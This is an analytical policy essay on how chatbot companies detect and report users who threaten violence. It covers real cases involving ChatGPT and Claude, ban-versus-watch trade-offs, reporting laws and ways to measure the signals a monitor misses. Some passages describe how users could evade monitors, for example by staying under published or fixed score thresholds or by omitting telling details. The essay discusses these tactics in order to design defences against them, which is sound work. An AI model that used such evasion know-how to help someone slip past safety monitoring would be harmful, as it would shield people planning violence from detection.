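A 2002 report by the US Secret Service and Department of Education examined 37 school attacks. In 81 per cent of them, at least one other person knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning it, and that person was nearly always a friend, schoolmate or sibling. Only 17 per cent of the attackers had threatened a target directly. In a 2018 FBI study of 63 active shooters, most of them adults, 56 per cent had revealed their intent to a third party. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings in the United States* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) found that the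 attacker had communicated their intent in just under half of 170 cases since 1966.

These studies began with people who had carried out attacks, whether or not they had talked about their plans beforehand, so they can estimate what share of attackers did. They leave out plans that failed because somebody heard about them and called the police, which makes leakage look rarer among planners than it is. But investigators look much harder for warnings after an attack, and an ambiguous remark can seem like an obvious warning once people know what followed, which makes leakage look more common.

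The figures are also about what attackers told people they knew, mostly without an automated monitor. Attackers' reasons for talking determine whether they would tell a chatbot, and whether they would keep doing so after hearing that the company reports users.

Some dangerous users are in crisis. Peterson and colleagues found that shooters who had been suicidal or had received counselling were more likely to have revealed their plans beforehand, which they interpret as a cry for help. Someone in that state may not think about who could read the message. Others may want somebody to stop them, and a monitor that calls the police gives them a way to make that happen. Publicity about police reports could encourage these users to type a threat.

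An attacker who wants an audience has more reason to post publicly than to write to a chatbot, because chats are private. But if he knows that the company's staff read alarming messages, or expects the police to publish his chats after the attack, he can reach an audience through the chatbot too.

Poor planning is another explanation. Some people reveal a plan because they need help with it and haven't considered the record they are leaving. They could easily learn from a news story about an arrest to leave out the incriminating details.

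Among the reasons people confide in chatbots, the feeling of privacy is probably the easiest to damage. A chatbot replies patiently and seems to have no one to tell, whereas a friend might be shocked or tell a parent. People may therefore tell a chatbot things they would never tell a friend, but only while they believe the conversation is private. In 2021 a 19-year-old, Jaswant Singh Chail, talked for several weeks with a companion chatbot he called Sarai before trying to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) describes how Chail saw Sarai as a partner and an angel whom he would meet again in the afterlife. It seems unlikely that he thought of those conversations as messages to a company.

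### Attackers who used chatbots

Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, wrote in a report released in July 2025 that he knew of no other case in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed an attack plan with a user. By December, Allen could list several such cases, including a foiled plot in Singapore, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers, the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and a mass stabbing at a school in Finland.

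The best-documented of them is the explosion outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025. A soldier from Colorado parked a Tesla Cybertruck full of fireworks and fuel there and shot himself, setting off the load. The explosion injured seven bystanders, but no one else died. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a republished New York Times report, draws on chat logs that OpenAI gave the Las Vegas police.

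Five days before the explosion, the man asked ChatGPT about Tannerite, a material that explodes when a bullet hits it. He wanted to know how much he could legally buy, what calibre of gun would set it off and where he could find supplies on his route to Nevada. He also asked which phones "do not require personal information for activation".

That last question suggests he was worried about being traced, yet he typed it into a service that kept a record. He may have seen the phone network as a way for the police to find him and ChatGPT as a kind of manual. Or he may not have cared whether investigators read his chats afterwards, since a man who expects to die needs to avoid attention only until the attack, which was five days away.

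He did not state a plan to attack in any of the quoted questions. He asked for separate pieces of practical help, and buying Tannerite is legal for most Americans, so a monitor would have had to combine the questions to see the danger. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team and before that at Google, told the New York Times that chats are still easier to judge than searches in some ways. He said a conversation contains much more material than a cryptic search like "how to bomb". He also warned about false alarms from fiction writers, people indulging a fantasy and researchers who invent threats to test the chatbot.

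OpenAI found these chats only after the police had identified the driver and an OpenAI investigator looked for his account. The company then created AutoInvestigator, an internal alert channel for worrying activity, so the bomber faced weaker monitoring than users do today. His case shows that a man who was cautious about one kind of trace could be careless about another. It can't show how someone behaves after hearing about police reports, because he typed his questions eight months before OpenAI told the public that it might report people.

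### Threats typed to Claude

More recently, Anthropic has reported a number of users to the police in 2026, most of the known ones after they threatened the company itself. Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), relaying the San Francisco Standard's review of police records, counts at least nine reports to San Francisco police this year about threats to Anthropic's staff. In five of these, the user had made the threat to Claude or in a customer support chat. The table adds two cases that other police forces handled.

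| When | What the user wrote | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June | An Oklahoma man, angry about a refund, said he would bring his pistol to the office | Anthropic reported him but, he says, did not remove him from the service |
| 29 July | A user planned to bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon | Anthropic reported the user the next day; no arrest is known |
| August | A man said he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights" | Anthropic reported and banned him; police had not arrested him by 4 September |
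| 26 September | A Florida woman said she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office | Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge |
| Reported in December | A man in South Korea threatened Anthropic's headquarters | Police visited him and found no dangerous materials |

The Florida woman is the only one of the five known to have been charged. According to the arrest report that Constantin describes, the day after her first threat she told Claude that she had got a new gun. Prosecutors charged her on 30 September under a state law against written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism, and the court scheduled an arraignment for 2 November. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used AI like a "diary".

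Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, infers that the arrested user didn't know Anthropic's employees could read her chats. That seems likely, though people also write recklessly in diaries they know a relative might open. If Wilkins is right, the user talked because the chatbot felt private, and publicity about her arrest could make others like her more careful.

The user who threatened to bomb the headquarters had almost the opposite attitude. This person wrote "NO YOU CALL 911" and told Claude to report the explosives, and Claude responded with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. The user also denied being in crisis. Monitoring can't frighten someone into silence if they are demanding that the police be told. In November the user told the Standard that AI does terrible damage to people with "neurodivergent profiles", and so seems to have wanted a grievance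 heard more than to keep a plan secret.

The other two men who spoke to the Standard also gave reasons that had little to do with secrecy. The Oklahoma man was furious because he had spent more than $1,000 on credits for an app he was trying to build and couldn't reach a human. The man with the supposed rifle said he had been joking and was embarrassed. Both had an obvious motive to make their threats sound harmless, but people commonly send alarming messages out of anger or as bad jokes, without thinking much about the consequences.

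So it is unclear how many of these people were dangerous. An Anthropic security employee considered the Oklahoma threat credible because a background check had found a history of violence, though he noted that the company has no office in that state. The analyst who reported the bomb threat did not find it credible because the deadline had passed without an attack. The employee who reported the August threat said he wasn't worried for his own safety. These cases are good evidence that people still type threats into monitored services, but the Las Vegas case is much stronger evidence that people who are about to commit violence do so.

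All of these cases also became public because someone revealed their plans to a chatbot. Suppose 20 people planning violence do this and become known. They could be 80 per cent of 25 such people on the service, or 1 per cent of 2,000. The known cases prove that some people still reveal their plans, but they don't show what share do.

The case of the Las Vegas bomber avoids part of this problem, because OpenAI looked for him after his attack and would have done so even if his chats had been innocent. A study that checked every attacker over several years in this way could estimate the share who had revealed a plan to a chatbot, much as the leakage studies do for friends and family. Allen's list can't provide that share, since it includes only attackers whose use of AI was already known and would leave out someone who used ChatGPT for cooking and kept quiet about his plans.

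### After the arrests became news

Some people have continued to make threats despite the publicity. OpenAI made at least 200 referrals between July and September 2026, about a year after it disclosed that it might go to the police and months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting made its monitoring international news. The San Francisco Standard published its story about the August threat on 4 September. The Florida woman typed her threat 22 days later, though she may never have seen the story, which ran on a local news site on the other side of the country.

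Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) appeared in December, two months after the Florida arrest made international news. If the man in South Korea wrote his threat after that arrest, he either hadn't heard of it or wasn't deterred by it.

Some people kept producing signals after Anthropic first noticed them. The company told the Wall Street Journal in July that it follows worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". According to The American Prospect, the Journal also found that Anthropic's security team was already tracking several people before the incidents that led to police reports. These people may not have known that Anthropic had noticed them, so we can't infer from their persistence how they would have reacted to a warning.

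The Oklahoma man, who knows about the monitoring, told the Standard that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do" and that he still uses Claude. So a police report doesn't always drive away a user who learns of it. His continued use doesn't show whether he would type another threat. If he has just learned not to vent his anger in the chat, both he and the company may be better off.

None of this shows whether threats became rarer after the arrests, because a few people could have carried on whether threats fell a lot, a little or not at all. Anthropic and OpenAI could use Penney's method on their own records. They would count flagged threats per million conversations each week, look for a sudden change after the Florida arrest became public, and check whether flags for something unrelated to the news, such as spam, changed in the same way. This would help separate users' reactions from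 changes in the detection software. Neither company has published such figures.

A test like that could still mislead, because news of an arrest gives people a reason to type threats they don't mean, to see whether the company reacts or to mock it for listening. If those threats replaced messages that other users had become too afraid to send, the weekly count would stay level even though the monitor was missing the users overseers most need to detect.

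## Ways of monitoring that lose less information

A company can't stop dangerous users from reacting to monitoring, but it controls much of what they react to, including what it publishes about its rules, how quickly it bans people and when it calls the police. Hardly anyone has tested these choices on chatbot users, so the case for each rests mostly on evidence from banned forums, therapy and banking.

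### What to tell users about the rules

A company could publish the exact conditions under which it flags a conversation, or only a general rule such as OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". With the exact conditions, a crime novelist could see that her conversations wouldn't be flagged, and outsiders could check whether the company follows its own policy. But a careful attacker could also learn what to leave out, much as bank customers split deposits to stay under a published reporting limit.

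Vague rules can also lose information, because users may overestimate what gets reported, as many psychologists did with the duty to warn. If people with violent thoughts believe that any mention of them leads to a police report, the company loses conversations in which it might have noticed someone getting worse.

The two groups need different information, though. A harmless user mainly wants to know how serious a threat must be before the company reports it, and whether a person checks first. Someone trying to evade the monitor is more interested in how the software scores messages. A company can therefore publish its reporting rules without revealing how the scoring works.

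Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, set out in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), would require chatbot companies to publish any criteria they have for telling the police about a risk to someone's life, and how many times they did so. The published version would have to omit the circumstances of each report and could omit confidential technical information. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would receive the fuller version.

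Publishing a rule also does less damage when the rule doesn't depend on details that a user can leave out. OpenAI's looser referral criteria, for example, don't depend on such details.

### Banning at once or watching longer

When OpenAI confirms a serious breach, it aims to "immediately revoke access". The ban stops ChatGPT from helping with the user's plan. It also protects the company from having to explain, after an attack, why it kept serving someone it knew was threatening violence. But the ban closes the one account the company knows to watch, and the user learns that somebody noticed.

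The risk of an attack during the wait is a reason to ban a user sooner only if the ban would prevent the attack. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people almost eight months after OpenAI banned her. A ban probably does more to stop a hacker who needs a strong model than someone thinking about committing a shooting, who can do that without one.

The choice between banning users and watching them depends partly on how many dangerous users later reveal enough to justify a referral to the police. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 accounts with violent messages too vague to refer, and 50 of the users will attack if nobody intervenes. Suppose again that a ban ends 10 per cent of plans and police attention ends half. Banning everyone stops 5 attacks. If the company watches instead, and 30 of the 50 write something that justifies a referral in time, the police stop 15. Watching stops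 more attacks than banning if more than 10 of the 50 reveal enough in time. The example leaves out any help the chatbot gives users with their plans while the company watches, which could reverse the result.

Companies can reduce the help a dangerous user gets without closing the account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for ChatGPT to share potentially dangerous information more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs. OpenAI would still see what the user writes, although some users will notice the change and guess the reason.

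Watching users needs a deadline and a named person who decides when it ends, or it may become an excuse for doing nothing. It also means staff secretly monitor people who may have broken no law, most of whom will never hurt anyone.

If a company bans someone, it can still keep their conversations. Bill C-34 would require social media companies to preserve violent content they remove for one year. The bill's chatbot rules contain no such requirement, so a company could delete the record of a banned user's threats before the police knew they needed it.

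### How serious a threat should be before the police hear of it

Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, thinks the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible. He wants lawmakers to make chatbot companies file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do when a transaction may involve a crime. He told the New York Times, in an article republished by The Star, that during his time at OpenAI the investigations team mainly reported child exploitation material, as federal law required.

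Marple also sees a conflict of interest. Reporting a user may reveal that ChatGPT gave that user something useful for an attack, so OpenAI has a reason not to report. OpenAI says it is cautious because a police interrogation is distressing for someone who turns out to be harmless. Both reasons could be true, and a legal duty to report would make the conflict of interest matter less.

The banking model has one clear advantage for preserving signals, which is that a report doesn't warn its subject as a ban does. American banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious-activity report. However, everybody would know that the law existed, and because suspicion is a low standard, many people with no violent plans would have reason to worry about it.

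Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, opposes a mandate. He argues that if the law makes technology companies do police work, they might become government agents, and the searches they now carry out privately could violate the Constitution. Courts might then exclude the evidence, making it harder to convict the people the law was meant to catch. Zadig doesn't oppose reporting itself, and he believes a company that learns of a threat has at least an ethical duty to act. He describes checking where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they could carry out the threat.

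His objection is strongest against a law that orders companies to search. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they discover but doesn't require them to look for it, and courts have generally found that this duty to report doesn't make companies government agents. A law on violent threats could follow the same pattern. But a company could then reduce its obligations by looking less, and the monitor would lose signals even if no user changed their behaviour.

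A company that voluntarily referred weaker signs might also break the law. Legal experts told the New York Times that American companies generally can't disclose users' conversations without a judge's permission. The exceptions include emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, which is close to OpenAI's published test. Marple's proposal would therefore need a new legal exception as well as a new duty.

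Mike German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, warns that more reports could overwhelm the police, who can do little with information that isn't timely, relevant and actionable. Whether the police would do worse than they do now depends largely on how companies sort the reports.

The service in the earlier example flags 10,500 people, 500 of them dangerous. Its reviewers pick out 600 urgent cases, of which 300 are dangerous, and the police have time to investigate 2,000 cases properly.

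| What the company sends | Cases investigated | Dangerous people found |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 600 urgent cases | 600 | 300 |
| All 10,500, unsorted | 2,000 | About 95 |
| All 10,500, urgent ones marked | 2,000 | About 328 |

Sending the police everything unsorted makes them miss two thirds of the people they would otherwise have found. Marking the urgent cases avoids that, but the remaining 1,400 investigations find only 28 more dangerous people and disturb 1,372 harmless ones, and each of those visits may teach others to keep quiet. If the publicity led a tenth of the 300 urgent cases to stop writing about their plans, the police would find 30 fewer people, more than the 28 they gained.

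New York University's Center on Tech Policy proposes a narrower arrangement, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*. Companies would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence after a human review, and decide for themselves how to handle worrying conversations that aren't clearly illegal. The law would require them to adopt and disclose a policy on escalating violent cases and hold them accountable for following it in good faith, but they would have no general duty to monitor.

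This answers much of what Zadig and German object to, and a disclosed policy would give outsiders something to check. But the word "specific" is a problem, because an account like the one OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting would probably fall in the category the proposal leaves to the company. Requiring specific threats also favours people careful enough not to name a target, whom OpenAI now tries to include by using looser criteria.

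### Offering help before calling the police

Someone who isn't about to act might accept help if the alternative were a police visit. Germany's Dunkelfeld project found that a promise of confidentiality brought in offenders the authorities didn't know about. The project didn't show that treatment stopped them from offending.

ThroughLine, a small New Zealand company, supplies crisis support to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When a chatbot detects a possible crisis, such as a risk of self-harm, ThroughLine matches the user with a nearby human-run service from its network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reports that ThroughLine is exploring a similar service for people who show signs of violent extremism. The service would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health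 services. In April the company was testing the technology but had set no release date.

ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, said people tell chatbots things they would be too embarrassed to tell a person. If the chatbot ends the conversation, nobody may learn of the crisis and the person may still have no support. Taylor has an interest in saying this because he sells an alternative to ending the conversation, but it fits what happened when platforms expelled extremists. The same Reuters article cites a 2025 study by New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which found that stricter moderation led sympathisers of militant groups to move to less regulated services such as Telegram.

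ThroughLine hadn't decided whether the new service would alert the authorities about dangerous users. If it does, users who find out may confide in it no more than in any other monitor. If it never reports anyone, it may hear about an attack that nobody else can prevent. A workable compromise would be to promise confidentiality except when a life is in immediate danger, and to explain that exception at the start, as many therapists do. A chatbot company can't honestly promise more confidentiality than that, because crisis lines sometimes call emergency services themselves.

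A company can also offer help while contacting the police. If a user names a school and says they will attack it tomorrow, the company needs to report them immediately, whatever support it offers. The case for trying help first is stronger for the much larger group of users whose messages are alarming but vague, because their conversations may never lead to violence and a police visit might persuade them to stop talking.

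OpenAI has begun to use a related approach against child abuse. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announces interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. If the company recorded how many of these people contacted a service and how many returned with a disguised request, it could learn something useful for dealing with violence too.

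### Sharing warnings between companies

When OpenAI bans someone for planning an attack, a rival company normally doesn't know about the ban if that person signs up there. Sharing warnings would make it harder to escape detection by changing services. Through a programme called Lantern, companies already share signals about accounts that break their child-safety rules.

Flags about violence are harder to share safely because each one is a company's opinion about what someone meant. In the earlier example of 10,500 flags, sharing every flag with other companies would expose 20 harmless users for each dangerous one. Companies would need to share only cases that a person had reviewed, remove names after a set time, and give people a way to correct mistakes.

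When one AI company warns others about a dangerous user, their response affects how much of that person's activity anyone can still see. If every large service bans the person, someone who still intends harm has a strong reason to move to a small app or a model run at home. If the services only watch the person's new accounts more closely, the person stays where someone can notice a threat. Either response depends on the companies recognising the person, which they may not do if the person has a new email address, phone and payment card.

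### Making reviews less predictable

Users can learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, but this is harder if the threshold moves. In the earlier example of strategic classification, 200 dangerous users learned to keep their scores between 50 and 69 because the monitor flagged only scores of 70 or more. Suppose the company instead sets the threshold at either 50 or 70, at random, each week. A user who keeps scoring in that range has a one in two chance of avoiding a flag in any week and a one in 16 chance of avoiding one for four weeks. The monitor would flag about 188 of the 200 within that time.

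Reviewers would have half as much extra work as if the line stayed at 50. Harmless users would gain much less. Those who regularly score between 50 and 69 would have the same 15 in 16 chance of being flagged within the month, so most would still lose their privacy.

Reviewers can also use random review to estimate how many dangerous users the monitor misses, but they can't choose conversations entirely at random, because dangerous users are too rare. If 1,000 of a service's billion users were dangerous, reviewers who read the chats of 100,000 random users would have only about a one in ten chance of finding even one dangerous user.

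Sampling users just below the line is more efficient. If 200 of the dangerous users were among 100,000 people with scores in the fifties and sixties, a random sample of 5,000 would include about ten. The company could estimate the total, provided its reviewers recognised all ten. It would still miss anyone whose disguise had lowered their score further.

The company should vary only the extra reviews and always review conversations that cross its normal threshold. Otherwise it could miss an attacker it would have caught in a different week, and may have to explain that to a victim's family.

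### Bills in Canada and the United States

Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to have their chatbots interrupt a conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves. The company would then have to direct the user to an appropriate crisis service where a person is available right then. The bill would not require companies to report threatening users to the police, although many people expected such a rule after Tumbler Ridge.

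The bill doesn't specify whether the conversation may continue afterwards or whether the company should find out if the user got help. A brief interruption could bring in a person better able to judge the danger, but a crude one would do what Taylor warns against and show users which sentences triggered it.

Future regulations could add other measures for these situations. The wording seems broad enough for a government to try to create a reporting duty this way, though someone would probably challenge it in court. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counts roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet and a commission that doesn't exist yet.

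Critics expect companies to report more people even without a duty to report them. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues in the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that a company can't know which chats to interrupt without examining all of them. He says companies facing unclear duties and large penalties will pass false alarms to the police, and users will censor themselves. *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, puts the maximum administrative penalty at $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater.

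Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that the bill says companies need not search proactively for harmful content, but Neilson is right that the chatbot rules depend on scanning. However, software can interrupt a chat without any employee reading it. The penalties are also for breaching the bill's duties, which don't include calling the police. Companies may still over-report, particularly once they have to publish their numbers and fear looking careless, but the bill gives them less reason to do so than Neilson suggests.

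Canada's Bill C-34 raises a constitutional worry like Zadig's. The government's statement on the bill's effect on rights, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights involved. Listing the right doesn't mean the bill violates it, since Canadian law allows limits that the government can justify.

The House of Commons began second-reading debate on the bill in October, and the heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). By 5 December, one day of public testimony was left (MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) follows the bill's progress). The committee will consider amendments in the new year, and the government can decide which ones pass because it has a majority. Most of the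 debate has been about barring under-16s from social media. In June, DLA Piper expected the rules to take years to come fully into force.

The bill is only one possible route. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (*B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, The Canadian Press, 2026). Days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant the existing bill (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, The Canadian Press, 2026).

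Several prominent American proposals address other problems. A House bill from June 2026 would make developers report dangerous capabilities in their models, but not dangerous users (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)). A Senate bill from July would require parental safeguards on companion chatbots and stop the chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)).

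*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a third proposal, a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. If the final version also overrode state rules on reporting users, researchers could not compare states with different reporting rules, the way Edwards compared states with different duty-to-warn rules. Any of these proposals that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

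### How a company could measure what it no longer sees

Companies could settle some of these arguments with their own records. In the earlier formula, the number of users seen depends on how many people plan harm (N), how many of them use the service (k), how many of those users reveal the plan (d) and how many of those who reveal it are caught by the monitor (r). Each method below helps with some of these factors.

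**Introducing a change in one region first** helps a company estimate the change's effect. Suppose it tells users in one region that staff may report threats, and waits several months before telling users elsewhere. In that time, confirmed threats fall from 100 to 70 per million users in the first region and from 100 to 95 elsewhere. The notice accounts for a fall of about 25 per million, because the rate would probably have fallen by 5 without it.

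The comparison works only if the same software runs in both regions and users in the second region don't hear about the notice. It therefore suits changes inside the app better than arrests, which make international news. Canada could provide a natural experiment if C-34's interruptions begin only there.

Referrals are too rare for this method. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent fall, a company would need roughly 670 referrals in each of two regions before the change and a similar number afterwards. At OpenAI's rate of just over 200 a quarter worldwide, collecting that many would take more than three years. Threats that reviewers have confirmed as breaches are a better measure because they are more numerous than referrals and involve fewer harmless users than automated flags do.

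A company could randomly choose which borderline users to warn, excluding anyone dangerous enough to refer. It could then follow, for example, 2,000 of these borderline users for three months.

| After three months | Warned (1,000) | Not warned (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Still writes threats | 300 | 500 |
| Uses the service without threats | 450 | 350 |
| No longer uses the service | 250 | 150 |

Half of the unwarned users also stopped writing threats, perhaps because they had calmed down. A company that looked only at the warned group would credit the warning with stopping 700 people, but comparing the two groups suggests that it stopped 200. Of those 200, about 100 left and about 100 stayed but wrote no more threats.

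The figures don't show how many of the 200 had a plan or gave one up. Reviewers could look for disguise by reading chats from both groups without knowing who had received a warning. Links to new accounts would reveal some of the people who only appeared to leave. For the rest, the company would need outside information, such as records of later arrests.

**Checking after every attack.** OpenAI looked for the attacker's account after the Las Vegas explosion. If all the large companies did this after every serious attack, including those the police prevented, they could estimate the factors that are otherwise hardest to see. Suppose there were 40 attackers over several years. Of these, 25 had used a company's chatbot (k = 63 per cent), 10 of the 25 had revealed something about their plans there (d = 40 per cent), and the monitor had flagged 6 of the 10 (r = 60 per cent). Recall would be 6 out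 of 25, or 24 per cent.

With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 43 per cent. Leaving out attacks that the police prevented would also understate recall. If referrals had stopped another six flagged users, the true figure would be 12 out of 31, or 39 per cent. A second account under a false name, like the one in the Tumbler Ridge case, can make a user look like someone who never used the service.

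Police requests for users' data offer a larger sample. When a request concerned a suspected violent offender, OpenAI could check whether its monitor had already flagged the account. Police learned of these people by means other than the monitor, so the share already flagged would be a rough estimate of the monitor's recall. The estimate would be too high if the people who come to police attention also talk most openly.

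**A company can compare its flags with crime outside the service.** If flagged threats fall by 30 per cent and police reports of violent threats fall by a similar amount, deterrence becomes a more likely explanation. If the police figures stay level, the company has probably lost signals. Violent attacks are too rare for this comparison, but threats against schools and cyberattacks on companies are common enough to count every month.

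The company would first have to exclude cases that began with its own reports, since fewer referrals would otherwise lower the police figures automatically. Policing also changes for unrelated reasons, so the comparison is more convincing if it covers several regions where the monitoring rules changed at different times.

### What OpenAI's first safety report would need to contain

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. It will cover the second half of 2026 and deal with preventing violence, other safety problems and how well the company's safeguards work, according to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026). A larger version of the October announcement, with a new total for referrals, would say almost nothing about lost signals. These figures would help:

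- The number of users at each stage, from automated flag to human review, ban and referral, with the total number of users. Each figure should count people as well as reports.
- The same figures for earlier periods, ideally from before August 2025, when OpenAI disclosed that it might contact the police. Rijo criticised the October figure for having no baseline.
- The date of every important change to the software, the referral criteria and what users see. Without these dates, nobody can tell a change in users from a change in the monitor.
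- What the police found after each referral, including how often they judged the person harmless, as far as they will say.
- How many banned users OpenAI caught returning, how long it took, and how many it discovered only because somebody outside the company told it.
- The results of test conversations planted to check detection, and of checks on known attackers, including those the monitor missed.

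OpenAI's new ability to end chats in which users fixate on violence could provide a useful test. Constantin reported that the rollout would begin within weeks of the 30 October announcement, so the report should cover some time before and after the rollout. If OpenAI published weekly figures and introduced the feature for some users earlier than others, readers could see whether people whose chats ended went quiet, left or carried on. If everyone got it at once, OpenAI should at least publish the date.

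The report could include all of this without revealing the software's exact scores or identifying anyone. In February, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence. The report should also say whether OpenAI moved the thresholds and what happened to missed cases and false alarms, though it needn't disclose the new thresholds.

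Bill C-34 would require some of these disclosures in Canada. Companies would have to publish how many times they notified the police and which forces they contacted, but not how many dangerous users they missed, how many returned after a ban or what the police found. The effectiveness checks in the chatbot rules mainly concern what the chatbot says and does, so a company could comply fully without testing how well it detects dangerous users.

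The bill would also let the regulator order companies to give data to accredited research organisations, which might finally allow outsiders to study how users react to warnings. But in the version before Canada's House of Commons, companies could not tell these researchers the circumstances in which they had notified the police. The researchers could count referrals, but would find it hard to judge whether companies had referred the right people.
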